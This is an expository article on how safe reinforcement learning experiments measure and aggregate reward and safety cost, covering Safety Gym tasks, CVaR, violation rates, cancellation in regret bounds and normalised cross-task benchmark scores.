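# Evaluation metrics for safe reinforcement learning: aggregating results across tasks and safety bounds

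## What a safe reinforcement learning experiment records

Reinforcement learning trains a piece of software, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is high when the action served the task. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks unsafe behaviour such as a collision. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible while keeping its cost within a limit. Researchers therefore have to judge an agent on both reward and cost. A single study can produce billions of measurements, and how researchers summarise them in one table determines which failures a reader can see.

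Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued for setting a limit on a separate cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. A designer who uses a penalty has to choose its size before training and has no way to calculate the correct size from a limit on harm. If the penalty is too small, the agent remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. A limit on a separate cost states the requirement directly. They also report the standard objection that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly.

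### A robot among hazards

PointGoal1 is a typical task. It is part of Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. A small simulated robot called Point moves on a flat surface, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal position, and each time it arrives, the goal moves to a new position.

The documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the details. Eight hazards and one vase lie scattered over the arena, in a layout that changes at random from episode to episode. An episode is one attempt, and it stops after 1,000 steps. At each step the robot earns

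$$r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t)\,\beta,$$

where $D_t$ is its distance from the goal after step $t$ and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Getting closer pays and backing away loses the same amount. Reaching the goal brings a bonus on top.

The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, which is often the quickest way to the goal. Safety-Gymnasium's description of its objects explains that the cost of a hazard grows with the depth of entry. A default setting, documented in Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask*, then converts every cost to 1 or 0 for the step, so a step just inside a hazard's edge incurs the same cost as a step at its centre. Hitting the vase incurs no cost at this level, so a robot that knocks it over in every episode can still have a perfect safety record. This is a small example of the objection about badly written cost functions.

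Two sums summarise an episode: the return, which is the total reward, and the episodic cost, which is the total cost. In PointGoal1, the episodic cost is the number of steps the robot spent inside hazards, so the same episodic cost of 25 can come from one slow crossing or 25 separate one-step incursions.

### The constrained problem

Written out, the problem that Ray and colleagues set their agents is

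$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all episodes the policy might produce, given random layouts and any randomness in its actions. The number $d$ is the cost limit, which papers also call a threshold, a bound or a budget. The whole model, with its states, actions, reward, cost and limit, is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent may on average spend up to 2.5% of its time acting unsafely.

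The cost a paper reports can differ from the cost its constraint limits. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with discounted sums, which multiply a cost incurred $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1, but they report plain episodic totals. At the value they use in training, $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard step halfway through an episode would add less than 0.007 to the discounted sum and 1 to the plain total. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on graphics processors for speed, likewise defines a discounted constraint and reports undiscounted costs. Its definition also requires the limit to hold from every starting state, whereas its test averages over 128 episodes.

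The limit applies to an average, so single episodes can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem. The agent can go left any number of times, receiving one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, before it goes right and receives no more of either. If expected damage may be at most 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Damage then averages 5, but one episode in six has none and about one in three has more than 5 (the chance of six lefts in a row is $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$). If instead damage may never exceed 5, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times in every episode and earns the same average reward.

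The constraint can also be written in other ways. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some limit the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Others cap the cost at every step, either on average or with certainty. Another option, not among the seven, is a constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which caps the average cost of a chosen worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10%, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that robotics requirements are often naturally stated as probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of hitting an obstacle in an episode, and that such a requirement is not equivalent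 to a limit on expected cost. Benchmarks still usually limit expected cost, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so existing algorithms can still be used.

### Steps, episodes, runs, tasks

The data from an experiment are nested. Steps make up an episode, and episodes make up a run, which is one complete training of an algorithm from one random seed (the number that fixes all the random draws). Each task-limit pair, meaning one task at one cost limit $d$, has several runs with different seeds. A study covers several tasks and sometimes several limits. Changing the limit normally means training again, because most constrained algorithms use $d$ during training.

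In the Safety Gym baseline experiments, Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 tasks with three seeds each, for 270 runs, all at a single limit of 25. A run lasted 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, with either of the two simpler robots, and ten times as long with the four-legged robot Doggo. The runs total about 10.8 billion steps. The table summarizing the whole suite has fifteen numbers, three per algorithm.

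More data at one layer cannot replace data at another. For example, all test episodes of a trained agent use the same policy, so running a thousand more measures that policy's behaviour very precisely but provides no information about what the algorithm would have learned from a different seed.

They also change the meaning of "violation rate". In a hypothetical example, the final policies from three PointGoal1 runs each complete 100 test episodes with $d = 25$. For each of the first two policies, 95 episodes have a cost of 10 and five have a cost of 45. For the third, 60 episodes have a cost of 10 and 40 have a cost of 60.

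| Unit counted | What counts as a violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The robot is inside a hazard | 1.8% |
| Episodes | The robot enters a hazard at least once | 100% |
| Episodes | Episodic cost exceeds 25 | 16.7% |
| Runs | Mean episodic cost of the run exceeds 25 | 33.3% |
| Tasks | Mean episodic cost over all three runs exceeds 25 | 0% |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same 300 episodes. The 0% arises because the two good runs average 11.75 and the bad one 30, which gives an overall mean of 17.8. Published metrics correspond to different rows of this table. Mestres and colleagues constrain the probability that the robot leaves the safe set even once in an episode, while the "Safe%" column in CRAX gives the percentage of environments in which an algorithm's cost was below 25. An algorithm can therefore score 100% on the CRAX measure and still exceed the limit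 in many episodes. Without a stated unit, "violation rate" is best reserved for the fraction of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit.

### While the agent learns, and afterwards

Each run also yields two safety records. One covers training, while the policy is still changing and the agent learns from its mistakes. The other covers the final policy, ideally on fresh episodes after learning has stopped. The two can differ completely, since a policy that ends up avoiding every hazard may have driven through hazards for thousands of episodes during training.

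Which record matters depends on where the training happens. Collisions in a simulator hurt nobody, but Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, where mistakes could harm people and damage equipment. They therefore wanted a measure that counts all of the agent's experience, and chose cost rate, the total training cost divided by the number of steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses a stricter version of the problem, in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as settings that require it.

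That move is far from complete. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and transferred them without further training to a humanoid robot and a small drone. For hardware used this way, the final policy's record and how closely the simulator matches reality are what matter. But their theory also covers training. With high probability, the constraint violation stays within a bound made up of the bias in the algorithm's estimates and a sampling error that shrinks as the agent collects more episodes per update.

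Not all studies record the final policy's performance separately from training. Tomilin and colleagues test the final policy separately, but Ray and colleagues take their end-of-training figures from the training record.

### Six algorithms

The same few algorithms appear in most benchmark tables:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves the policy in small steps by restricting how far each update can move it. It takes no account of cost, so it serves as a reference for how much return is available when safety does not matter.
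- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost, times a multiplier, from PPO's objective. The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.
- The PID variant of PPO-Lagrangian, which appears as PPOPID or CPPO-PID, adjusts the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard feedback device that engineers also use in cruise control. The controller responds to the current excess, its accumulated history and its rate of change, which damps the swings in cost that the plain method tends to produce.
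- CPO (constrained policy optimisation) works out afresh, at every update, the best small policy change that should keep expected cost within the limit. It relies on approximations to do so, and they sometimes lead to bad updates.
- P3O adds a penalty for cost whose coefficient grows when the agent violates the constraint, with no separate update rule for a multiplier.
- FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) first solves for the ideal constrained update without regard to the neural network, then finds the network settings that come closest to it.

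### Why return and cost belong together

In PointGoal1 a robot that never moves has an excellent safety record. Its distance from the goal stays the same, so its return is zero, and as long as it did not start inside a hazard its cost is zero too. Wandering about is little better. Between one goal and the next the distance terms in the reward cancel, leaving only $\beta$ times the net progress, so a robot that drives in careful circles also ends with a return near zero. (Standing still is not safe everywhere. Some Safety Gym tasks include gremlins, objects that move around and can run into the robot.)

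Agents do end up like this. The figures below come from Ji and colleagues, who used a cost limit of 25. In DoggoGoal2, the four-legged robot has the same kind of task among ten hazards and ten vases, but here the vases carry a cost.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | DoggoGoal2 return | DoggoGoal2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 42.04 | 123.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
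| PID variant | 8.15 | 26.31 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| FOCOPS | 14.77 | 32.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Four constrained algorithms had zero cost on DoggoGoal2, but their returns show that none of them learned the task. PPO's return of 42.04 shows that the robot can reach goals, though PPO incurred nearly five times the permitted cost. Ray and colleagues had found much the same on Safety Gym's six Doggo tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian's average return, as a fraction of PPO's, was 0.0 and its excess cost was close to zero. They took this to mean that the constrained algorithms could not learn to walk and stay safe at the same time.

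On PointGoal1, all four constrained algorithms moved and reached goals but finished above the limit. CPO exceeded the limit by about 10% and achieved most of PPO's return, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by half and achieved less than half of PPO's return. The two are equally unsafe under a strict pass-or-fail rule. A ranking by return alone would put unconstrained PPO first on both tasks.

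## What each safety number implies

A trained policy's cost varies from episode to episode, and a safety metric summarizes that variation in one number. Several relations between the common metrics follow from their definitions alone, so they hold for every policy on every task. These relations only establish what is possible, for example that a policy with a low average cost can still have episodes with very high cost. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained agents have such episodes.

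### Five metrics and one example

Write $C$ for the episodic cost of a randomly drawn episode and $d$ for the cost limit. Five metrics cover most of what papers report at the level of episodes:

- The mean episodic cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, is the quantity that the standard constraint keeps at or below $d$.
- The violation probability, $P(C > d)$, is the chance that an episode exceeds the limit. The violation rate is its estimate from a finite number of episodes.
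- The expected excess cost, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - d)]$, is the average amount over the limit, where an episode within the limit counts as zero.
- The conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.
- The maximum cost is the lowest value that $C$ never exceeds.

The formal definition of CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

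where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that separates the cheapest fraction $u$ of episodes from the rest. In practice this means sorting and averaging. For the worst 10%, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, run 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs.

They also give an example with a cost limit of $d = 25$. A policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is $1{,}000/100 = 10$, which is within the limit, and its violation rate is 10%. Each of the ten bad episodes exceeds the limit by 75, so the mean excess over all episodes is $750/100 = 7.5$. The CVaR over the ten worst episodes is 100, four times the limit.

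The table compares this policy with four other invented policies for PointGoal1, where an episode's cost can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000.

| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean | Violation rate | Mean excess | CVaR, worst 10% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 10% | 7.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 at 25 | 25 | 0% | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 at 0, 96 at 26 | 24.96 | 96% | 0.96 | 26 | 26 |
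| 98 at 0, 2 at 100 | 2 | 2% | 1.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 98 at 0, 2 at 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 19.5 | 200 | 1,000 |

All five policies satisfy the standard constraint. The policy with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has the worst mean cost, although it never breaks the limit. The policy that exceeds the limit by a single step in each of 96 episodes has the worst violation rate. The policy that leaves the robot inside hazards for two whole episodes is the worst on the remaining three metrics, although its violation rate is only 2%.

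### How far one number limits another

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of episodes cost at least $k$ times the limit. Those episodes alone contribute at least $p \cdot kd$ to the mean, and since no episode has a negative cost, the others cannot bring that contribution down. So $\mathbb{E}[C] \ge p \cdot kd$, and if the mean is at most $d$,

$$P(C \ge kd) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{kd} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

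By Markov's inequality, if the mean cost is within the limit $d = 25$, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in forty can have a cost of 1,000 or more. The bound is too weak to be useful for costs just above the limit, as the policy with 96 violations shows. Tightening it requires knowing more about the policy, because 25 episodes with a cost of 100 and 75 with a cost of zero have a mean of exactly 25.

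By the same reasoning, the mean gives an upper bound on CVaR. The worst 10% of episodes contribute $0.1 \times \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ to the mean and the others contribute zero or more, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is at most ten times the mean. The policy with ten episodes at 100 reaches that bound.

A limit on CVaR gives much stronger guarantees than a limit on expected cost. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average over all episodes, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le d$ implies $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. It also keeps the violation probability below 10%, because if a tenth or more of the episodes exceeded $d$, the average of the worst tenth would too. When 100 test episodes meet the CVaR limit, at most nine of them can exceed $d$. Applying Markov's inequality to the worst tenth gives $P(C \ge kd) \le 0.1/k$. With $d = 25$, at most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 100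 or more, compared with 25% under a limit on expected cost.

Neither implication holds in reverse. The policy with ten episodes at 100 has a mean within the limit and a violation rate of 10%, but its CVaR is four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" when $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le d$ and note that such a policy may still have some episodes over the limit. The invented policy with two episodes at 100, for instance, is tail-safe with a CVaR of 20.

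Expected excess cost has a useful relation to CVaR. Averaged over the worst tenth, $C - d$ is at most the average of $\max(0, C - d)$ over those same episodes, which is at most ten times the excess averaged over all episodes. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \;\le\; d + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C-d)]}{0.1}.$$

For the policy with ten episodes at 100, the right-hand side is $25 + 75 = 100$, which is the policy's actual CVaR. Readers can therefore use a paper's reported mean excess to bound CVaR from above for the same episodes, even if the paper reports no tail metric.

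The next table lists the worst cases for episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 per step. Each row assumes one guarantee and gives the highest value each metric could still take. The entries in a row come from different policies.

| Guarantee | Mean | Violation probability | Chance of cost ≥ 100 | Expected excess | CVaR, worst 10% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ≤ 25 | 25 | 96% | 25% | 24.4 | 250 | 1,000 |
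| Violation probability ≤ 10% | 122.5 | 10% | 10% | 97.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected excess ≤ 2.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% ≤ 25 | 25 | 9.6% | 2.5% | 2.4 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Maximum ≤ 25 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A low violation probability gives little protection on its own. Even if only one episode in ten exceeds the limit, the mean can be almost five times the limit, because the violation probability doesn't restrict how far an episode can exceed it.

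Researchers sometimes use these implications to replace a constraint that is hard to train on with an easier one. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that control engineers have used this way. It states that the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding the expected number to 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most 10% of episodes contain an unsafe step. But the replacement can reject policies that satisfy the original constraint. A robot that enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and then stays there for 30 steps averages 0.3 unsafe steps per episode, so it fails the 0.1 limit despite being well within the 10% limit. With the usual limit of 25 steps, the inequality only bounds the probability by 25, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

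Mestres and colleagues also show that, with a suitable cost, a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of a violation. Their own method doesn't need such a cost, because its constraint can be the expectation of any function of the whole episode. To limit the probability of a violation, they use a function that depends only on whether the robot stayed in the safe set throughout, so the algorithm trains on that probability directly.

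Algorithms that constrain only the mean cost don't distinguish between policies whose costs are spread differently. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier according to the difference between mean cost and the limit, so two policies with the same mean cause the same adjustment. In the toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, the random policy and a fixed policy that always goes left five times have the same average damage and reward. But the random policy has an expected excess of 2.0 over the limit of 5, a CVaR of 17.6 for the worst 10%, and no ceiling on its damage. The fixed policy is better on every safety metric except the mean.

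### Clipping before or after averaging

"Constraint violation" in a results table can mean two calculations. One averages the episode costs, subtracts the limit $d$, and replaces a negative result with zero (clipping), which gives $\max(0, \mathbb{E}[C] - d)$. The other subtracts the limit and clips for each episode before averaging, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - d)]$. For the policy with ten episodes at 100, the first calculation gives $\max(0, 10 - 25) = 0$ and the second gives 7.5.

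The difference arises because safe episodes leave part of their allowance unused. Mean cost equals the limit plus the mean excess minus the mean unused allowance, which here is $25 + 7.5 - 22.5 = 10$. The unused allowance from the 90 clean episodes is three times the excess from the ten bad ones. Clipping each episode before averaging removes the unused allowance, so it can never lower the result.

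Costs can be clipped per episode, per run or after averaging all runs, and the choice changes the reported violation. The three hypothetical PointGoal1 runs described earlier had mean costs of 11.75, 11.75 and 30, from episodes costing 10, 45 or 60. Clipping each episode gives a mean excess of 5.33. Clipping each run's mean cost gives 1.67, because only the third run is over the limit. Clipping the overall mean of 17.8 gives zero. If a table reports "violation: 0" without stating where the clipping happened, readers can't tell whether every episode stayed within the limit or only the overall mean did.

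One argument for clipping late is that most algorithms train on a limit on the mean. Clipping each episode can give a positive score to a policy that meets this limit exactly, as it does for the random policy in the toy problem. Comparing the policy's mean with $d$ is therefore the right check for a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm solved its optimisation problem, but someone affected by the robot's individual episodes needs the excess calculated for each episode.

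### Can a safe episode pay for an unsafe one?

Learning theorists met the same choice when they defined regret, which adds up how far an agent falls short over the whole of its learning. For a safety constraint, let $J_C(\pi_k)$ be the expected episodic cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$. Over $K$ episodes there are two natural totals:

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad R_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

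Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compared $R$ and $R_+$ and called the weakness of $R$ "error cancellations", because episodes below the cost limit $d$ offset episodes above it. Suppose $d = 25$ and an agent alternates between a policy with expected cost 50 and one with expected cost 0. After every second episode, $R$ is back at zero, while $R_+$ has grown by another 25. An upper bound on $R_+$ is therefore also an upper bound on $R$, but $R_+$ can grow without limit even when $R$ is bounded.

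Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode, and proved that $R_+$ grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. For two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation and are closer to what practitioners use, they could prove such a bound only for $R$. They left open whether Lagrangian algorithms could also achieve the bound on $R_+$.

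In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) trace the obstacle to how Lagrangian methods behave, not just to a gap in the proofs. The policy and multiplier oscillate around the solution, so the agent alternates between exceeding the cost limit and falling below it. The average over all episodes converges, but the individual policies may not.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave an early bound without cancellations. Its algorithm first runs a policy that is strictly within the limits, which adds nothing to the constraint regret, and then begins to explore. Müller and colleagues judged that this approach required too much computation. Their own algorithm adds terms to the objective that damp the oscillations, and they proved that its $R_+$ grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$.

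From that bound, Müller and colleagues derive a limit on the number of episodes with large violations. Every episode in which the policy's expected cost is at least $\varepsilon$ over the limit adds at least $\varepsilon$ to $R_+$, so there can be at most $R_+/\varepsilon$ of them, and their share of all episodes must tend to zero. (This is Markov's argument again.) The decline may be very slow, though. If the average violation shrank only as fast as $K^{0.93}/K$, halving it would take about 20,000 times as many episodes. They found better behaviour in simulation than their theory guarantees, using step sizes they had chosen by experiment.

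Those simulations show that the choice of total can reverse the ranking of algorithms on the same runs. They used a small, randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. Each algorithm was run five times with the best of six settings. The ordinary Lagrangian algorithms did better than the damped ones on the total that allows cancellation, but worse on the total that does not, because they kept breaking the constraint for as long as they ran. This shows that cancellation occurs in practice, but a problem this small cannot show how large the effect is for a neural network controlling a robot.

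Müller and colleagues argue that driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing a car into a wall. Their measure, $R_+$, stops safe policies from offsetting unsafe ones, but it still lets good episodes offset bad ones under the same policy, because it clips the expected cost of each policy and not the cost of each episode. An agent that always used the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred would have $J_C = 10$ every time and an $R_+$ of zero.

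### Two metrics that disagree in an experiment

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) provides measured examples of cases where metrics diverge. It studies policies whose network weights stay fixed after training and that adapt to a new task by using the growing record of their own actions, rewards and costs. The baseline, Safe AD, learns by imitating the recorded histories of a teacher that searches for the task and then exploits what it found. The paper's new method, A-Lag, applies a Lagrangian multiplier at test time to make actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and updates the multiplier after every episode.

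In the Ant environment, a simulated four-legged robot incurs cost whenever it runs faster than a hidden speed limit. Each test runs the policy for ten episodes with a cost limit drawn at random between 0 and 15. The figures below are means over three training seeds. The last column is mean excess divided by violation rate, which is the average amount by which a violating episode exceeds its limit.

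| Method (Ant) | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Mean excess | Overshoot per violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 35.6% | 2.17 | 6.1 |
| A-Lag, multiplier held at zero | 289.0 | 3.54 | 21.0% | 1.56 | 7.4 |
| A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 18.4% | 2.23 | 12.1 |

A-Lag has 26% lower mean cost than Safe AD and about half the violation rate, but slightly more excess, because its violations exceed the limit by about twice as much on average. Mean cost is hard to interpret because the limit changes from test to test. Both methods have a mean cost below the average limit of 7.5, yet Safe AD exceeds its limit in more than a third of its episodes.

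The difference in mean cost between A-Lag and Safe AD is reasonably well supported. A-Lag had the lower mean cost in all three seeds, and the 95% interval for the difference, which Kwon and colleagues obtained by resampling the test tasks, excludes zero. They report neither an interval nor per-seed results for excess cost, and they treat the two values as the same, at about 2.2. The 0.06 gap between those values does not establish that A-Lag is worse on excess cost. We can safely conclude that A-Lag had a sizeable reduction in mean cost and violations, but no measurable reduction in excess cost.

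The two versions of A-Lag make a cleaner comparison because they share the same trained weights and differ only in the multiplier. Switching the multiplier on reduced the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% and raised mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08, and the intervals for both changes exclude zero. Mean excess also rose. However, these intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. Across the three seeds, mean cost changed by −0.06, +0.22 and +1.45, so most of the increase comes from one training run.

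HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with the same kind of hidden speed limit, shows the opposite pattern. A-Lag broke its limit more often than Safe AD (15.8% of episodes against 12.3%) but by less on average, with a mean excess of 1.99 against 2.46. Its mean cost was also lower, although the interval for that difference includes zero. Kwon and colleagues note that earlier work on safe in-context learning judged safety by mean cost alone, and they recommend reporting violation rate and excess together.

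### What a reliable metric needs

A metric should track the harm its users care about, so the right choice depends on how that harm builds up. If every step in a hazard wears a robot's wheels by the same amount, the mean is the right choice, because a hundred steps in one episode do as much damage as one step in each of a hundred episodes. If a part breaks once exposure passes 25 steps and further exposure makes no difference, violation probability fits better. Expected excess suits harm that keeps growing beyond the limit. CVaR suits an operator who can tolerate ordinary losses but not a run of very bad ones, and maximum cost suits one who cannot accept a single violation. None of these metrics captures harm that the cost function leaves out, such as contact with the vases in PointGoal1.

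Researchers should also not be able to improve a safety number by hiding failures. Mean cost allows this, because lower costs in the safe episodes can offset worse disasters. Violation rate doesn't measure severity, so it stays at 10% if the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each instead of 100. A policy could lower its violation rate by replacing twenty slight violations with ten disastrous ones. Neither trick works on expected excess or CVaR, but adding easy episodes to the test dilutes both. If 400 episodes without cost join the original hundred, mean excess falls from 7.5 to 1.5 and CVaR from 100 to 20, and the policy becomes tail-safe without any change in how it behaves. Adding easy episodes doesn't lower maximum cost, but running fewer episodes can. All five metrics therefore require the suite to fix which episodes count and how many there are. They also need to be reported with the return,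 because a robot can stay safe by doing nothing.

*Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (Fan and Li, 2019) rejects some older safety measures because they require too much computation in large environments, and another because it needs constant human monitoring. The five episode-level metrics avoid both problems because they can be calculated from a list of episodic costs. They differ in how many episodes they need. For the policy with ten episodes at 100, a fresh test of 100 episodes estimates the mean as 10 with a standard error of 3, and the violation rate as 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The CVaR estimate is biased low, averaging about 88 when the true value is 100. It is the mean of the worst ten episodes, so it falls below 100 when a test has fewer than ten bad episodes but cannot rise above 100 when a test has more. At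 this sample size, all five metrics can fail to show rare disasters. If one episode in a thousand costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, a test of 100 episodes contains no disaster nine times out of ten, and all five metrics are then zero.

Finally, a number should mean the same thing on different tasks and at different limits. Fan and Li ask for a safety metric that applies to any safety-critical domain, whatever the task. They therefore reject variability as a measure of risk, since a policy with little variation can still be dangerous. (One that costs 100 in every episode has no variance.) The meaning of raw cost also depends on the task. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, a cost of 15 amounts to half of a 30-step episode in a grid world but 7.5% of a 200-step episode in Ant. Violation rate has the same unit on every task, but breaking a generous limit in 10% of episodes does not mean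 the same thing as breaking a strict one that often. Dividing mean cost, excess or CVaR by $d$ puts them on a scale where 1 equals the size of the limit, but the ratio grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. Ant's limits start at zero, where the division is impossible, so comparisons there have to use the violation rate and the excess in its original units.

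## Benchmark comparisons: combining results across tasks

In a benchmark study, researchers train several algorithms on many tasks and get a grid of returns and costs. To rank the algorithms, they have to reduce that grid to one or two numbers per algorithm. Ray and colleagues did this for Safety Gym in 2019, and later studies use variations of their method.

### Scores relative to an unconstrained agent

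Raw returns can't be averaged sensibly across tasks, because a good return is about 26 in PointGoal1 and several thousand in some of the CRAX tasks. Ray and colleagues therefore compared every run with what unconstrained PPO achieved on the same task. For a run with mean return $J_r$ and mean episodic cost $J_c$, they calculated

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \text{normalised violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)},$$

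where $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. A normalised return of 1 matches PPO. A normalised violation of 0 means that the run's mean cost was within the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

The PointGoal1 results from Ji and colleagues show how the formula works. PPO's cost was 48.20, which is 23.20 over the limit of 25. CPO was 2.44 over, so its normalised violation is 0.11, and PPO-Lagrangian was 12.62 over, which gives 0.54. CPO's normalised return is 0.78, and PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.47.

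Ray and colleagues averaged these scores over 18 tasks, with three runs each. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an older algorithm related to PPO that also ignores cost.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns. CPO therefore ranks below both Lagrangian methods, despite having more than twice their return. This rule suits requirements that have a saturation point. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually do, because once they are met, reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer.

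All five algorithms would fail the rule if it were taken literally, since none has a violation of exactly zero. For averages, Ray and colleagues require a violation of zero "or within noise of zero", but don't say how much noise is acceptable. Among algorithms that pass, one beats another only if it does better on both return and cost rate, their measure of harm during training. This leaves the two Lagrangian methods unranked, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the slightly lower cost rate.

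A small average violation can also hide a large failure. With three runs on each of the 18 tasks, a single run as unsafe as PPO adds 1/54, or 0.0185, to the average. TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.018 could come from one such run and 53 with almost no violation, or from 54 runs that each exceeded the limit by about 2% of PPO's excess, and an operator would treat these cases very differently.

### When safe tasks offset unsafe ones

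The normalised violation clips each run at zero before averaging, so a run far below the limit on one task can't cancel a violation on another. Offsets between tasks are even harder to defend than offsets between episodes, because the tasks may stand for different machines in different places, and a robot arm that stays well below its limit doesn't make a vehicle safer.

The following invented example has three methods, four tasks and a cost limit of 25. Each method's return, as a fraction of PPO's, is the same on all four tasks.

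| Method | Costs on the four tasks | Return on each task | Mean cost | Mean excess | Tasks within limit | Worst task | Return counted only where safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 80 | 0.6 | 20 | 13.75 | 75% | 80 | 0.45 |
| B | 27, 27, 27, 27 | 0.8 | 27 | 2 | 0% | 27 | 0 |
| C | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 0.2 | 24 | 0 | 100% | 24 | 0.20 |

Method A has the lowest mean cost because its three tasks within the limit offset a fourth at more than three times the limit. Once each task's excess is clipped at zero, A has by far the largest mean excess. B has less excess than A but satisfies the limit on no task, so it ranks above A on mean excess and below A on the share of tasks within the limit. The worst-task cost reveals A's failure but ignores the other three tasks. Adding tasks can raise this cost but never lower it, so worst-task costs from suites of different sizes are not comparable.

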